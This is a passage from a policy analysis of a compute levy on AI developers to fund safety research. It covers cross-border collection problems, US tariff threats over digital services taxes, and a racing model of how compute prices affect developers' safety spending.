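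Applying the idea to training is harder. Suppose developers B and F each train with 1,000 units of compute and make a quarter of their sales in country Y. B is based in Y, and F is based in a country without a levy.

| Rule in country Y | B pays | F pays |
|---|---|---|
| Levy on developers based in Y | $45m | $0 |
| The same levy, plus a charge on foreign models in proportion to sales in Y | $45m | $11.25m |
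| Charge on both developers in proportion to sales in Y | $11.25m | $11.25m |

The second rule treats the developers equally in Y's market, where each makes a quarter of its sales and pays $11.25 million. But B also pays $33.75 million for training that supports its sales abroad, where F pays nothing. The third rule removes that disadvantage, but it cuts the revenue from the two companies by 60%, from $56.25 million to $22.5 million. Like any charge based on sales, it does not cover unreleased models, which makes it a poor replacement for a levy meant to pay for safety work.

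Y would need F's training records, which F may refuse to provide. Y could then charge F on a deliberately high estimate until it submitted audited figures, as the oil pollution fund does when governments don't report. Models with openly published parameters are a larger problem, since a company can download one for free and run it on its own machines. Chicago charges no lease tax when customers use a computer for free, and a sales-based levy would likewise miss free downloads.

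Chicago shows that a government can tax remote computing even when the computers are outside its territory. The city bases the tax on where the customer uses the service, and generally presumes that each employee uses it at their main office. If a provider has too little connection with Chicago to collect the tax, the customer must pay it directly. Courts can reject such presumptions, as the Illinois Supreme Court did in 2017 when it invalidated the city's ruling on where customers use rented vehicles. An employee's office would also be a poor guide to where a levy should apply, because a few researchers can start a $100 million training run from anywhere.

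### American threats over digital services taxes

A charge on foreign developers' sales would resemble a digital services tax, which applies to a technology company's revenue from users in a country. The United States has repeatedly made threats over such taxes.

Canada gave in and dropped its 3% tech tax late on Sunday 29 June 2025, a day before the first payment was due and two days after President Trump ended trade talks. TRT World's *Canada's Carney 'caved' to Trump on tech tax* reports that the White House said Prime Minister Mark Carney had "caved". Western Standard's *Petition calls on Carney government to restore $3.7 billion Google tax* (2026) describes a later hearing in which an opposition politician asked the trade minister for a single American concession in return, and the minister named none.

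The decision restarted the talks but didn't produce a lasting agreement. AFP's *US, Canada fail to reach trade pact to avert Trump tariffs* (2026) reported in August that negotiations had failed and that Carney had promised to match American tariffs "dollar for dollar". Canada had also agreed to stop requiring streaming companies to pay for Canadian content, but the United States still objected to its streaming law. Even so, *Carney says he won't backtrack on digital services tax, streamers' CanCon payments* (Karadeglija, 2026) reported that Carney refused in September to restore the digital tax.

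The May 2025 trade agreement between the UK and the United States left the UK's 2% digital services tax in place (West, *Trump Tariff Tracker*, 2026). In April 2026, Trump said he would "probably put a big tariff" on the UK unless it dropped the tax. In July, the United States put British and Canadian goods in the same group for a new 10% tariff. Mondaq's *Global Tariffs, Repackaged* (2026) gives forced labour in supply chains as the official reason, so the equal rates are only weak evidence that Canada gained nothing by giving up its own tax.

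Trump had already made a much broader threat in June, when he said that any country imposing a digital services tax would immediately face a 100% tariff, regardless of its trade agreements (CBS News, *Trump vows immediate 100% tariff if countries levy digital services tax*). The European Union had ratified a trade agreement with the United States a day earlier and did not back down (Stan, 2026, *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes*). France, Italy and Austria already had digital taxes, yet the July measures generally brought the combined tariff on EU goods to only 10%. No 100% tariff over these taxes appeared to have taken effect by early December.

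In November António Costa, the president of the European Council, proposed an EU-wide 3% tax on companies with more than €750 million in worldwide revenue and at least €50 million in Europe. TechCentral.ie's *White House opposes proposed European tax on Big Tech* reports support from France, Spain, Italy and Denmark, but every member state would have to agree, and Ireland strongly opposes the plan. The US State Department restated its opposition as EU leaders met.

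The US government can also apply pressure without mentioning digital taxes. On 25 November it proposed tariffs of up to 15% on EU goods over excess industrial capacity, which could rise to 20% if it found the EU's commitments unsatisfactory, according to National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026).

These cases suggest that the threat of retaliation can stop a tax in a country that depends heavily on the American market, while larger economies have more room to resist. A safety levy would involve smaller sums. American companies pay an estimated $2.96 billion a year in digital services taxes, according to Townhall, whereas country Y collected $37.6 million in the earlier example of a levy based on sales. But the United States objects partly on principle. According to a 2025 White House document quoted by Western Standard, "Only America should be allowed to tax American firms." The dispute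 would be avoided if the United States collected the levy itself and contributed an agreed share to a pooled fund.

### When dearer compute makes developers safer

A levy also affects how developers use the compute they buy. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers that compete to build a powerful AI system. Each buys compute at price r and divides it between performance (Xₚ), which helps it win the race, and safety (Xₛ). Performance is

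p = B × Xₚ^β

where B is the developer's productivity and β is the percentage by which performance rises when Xₚ rises by 1%. Safety is

s = A × Xₛ^α / p^θ

Here A and α play the same roles for safety work. The exponent θ measures how much harder it is to make a more capable system safe. The result, s, is the odds that the developer avoids a disaster, so s = 9 means a 90% chance of avoiding one.

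A developer's chance of winning, q, is its share of total performance. In the main version of the model, every developer can cause a disaster, and the chance that none does is

σ = product of s / (1 + s) for all developers

If the winner's prize is worth 1 and a disaster costs a developer d, its expected payoff is

σ × q − (1 − σ) × d − r × (Xₛ + Xₚ)

More spending on performance raises a developer's chance of winning but also the risk that nobody gets the prize. Jensen and colleagues used a computer program to adjust each developer's choices in turn until no developer could do better by changing its own.

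For identical developers, they found that a higher compute price makes a disaster less likely only if θ is greater than α/β. Dearer compute reduces both kinds of work. Less safety work makes disaster more likely, while lower performance makes the system easier to keep safe. If a developer multiplies both uses of compute by the same number c, its odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of

c^(α − θ × β)

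Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the dividing line is θ = 1, and the developer starts with a 90% chance of avoiding a disaster. If it cuts both uses of compute by 20%, the chance rises to 91.0% when θ is 2 and falls to 89.5% when θ is 0.5. If a 5% levy cut both uses by about 5%, the chance would rise to only 90.2% when θ is 2. In the full model, developers can also change how they divide their compute, but the dividing line stays the same.

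Nobody appears to have measured θ for frontier models. Jensen and colleagues mention an experiment in which harmless and helpful language models improved at similar rates as they grew, and suggest that cheaper compute might raise safety in such a case. It is therefore unclear whether a levy's effect on compute prices would help or harm safety.

The model also gives reason for concern about helping weaker competitors. In one example, a developer gets twice as much performance as its rival from the same work, and the government can halve the compute price for either of them. When extra performance makes safety moderately harder, subsidising the stronger developer is best, because a comfortable lead allows it to spend more on safety. When extra performance makes safety much harder, offering no subsidy is best. Helping the weaker developer can be the better choice when θ is low and every developer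 can cause a disaster.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a related result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed. An exemption that helps entrants could therefore help competition but harm safety. But an allowance is a far smaller subsidy than half-price compute. It also doesn't change the price of an extra unit for a developer already above the threshold, so in the model it would not affect how that developer divides its compute.

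The model makes several simplifying assumptions that matter for a levy. Developers can't enter or leave the race, they choose only once, and they know one another's abilities. The prize for winning is fixed, so the winner gains nothing extra from building a better AI system. Jensen and colleagues checked the results on a finite set of test values but did not prove them mathematically.

### Spending the revenue on shared safety research

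Jensen and colleagues' equations don't include levy revenue or research that developers share, so the effect of spending the revenue on such research must be inferred from them. Useful shared research would increase A, the amount of safety that each developer gets from its own safety work.

If θ is 0.5 in the example above, a 5% rise in the price of compute lowers each developer's odds of avoiding a disaster by about 1.2%. Shared research that increased A by 1.2% would cancel this. A larger increase would make developers safer than they were without the levy. If θ is above 1, the higher price and the research both improve safety.

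Developers would probably respond by doing less safety work of their own. When α is 0.5 and disasters are already unlikely, the equations imply that a 10% increase in A reduces each developer's safety compute by about 6%, so its odds of avoiding a disaster improve by roughly 6.6% instead of 10%. The fund could limit this loss by paying for work that developers would not do themselves, such as independent tests of their models. Some safety research also helps developers build more capable models, which would increase B and could speed up the race.

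*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* gives a reason to spend levy revenue early, because its model treats safety knowledge as a stock that reduces all later risk. In one scenario, moving compute from customers to safety research, most heavily at the start, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 25% to 14%. The scenario models one regulated laboratory and no rivals, and customers lose 11.5% of the services they would otherwise have received during the period. They would give up much less under a 5% levy on training.

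If the fund publishes its research, foreign developers that pay no levy can use it too. Developers that pay may resent this, but in the version of the model where any developer can cause a disaster, they benefit when an untaxed rival becomes safer.
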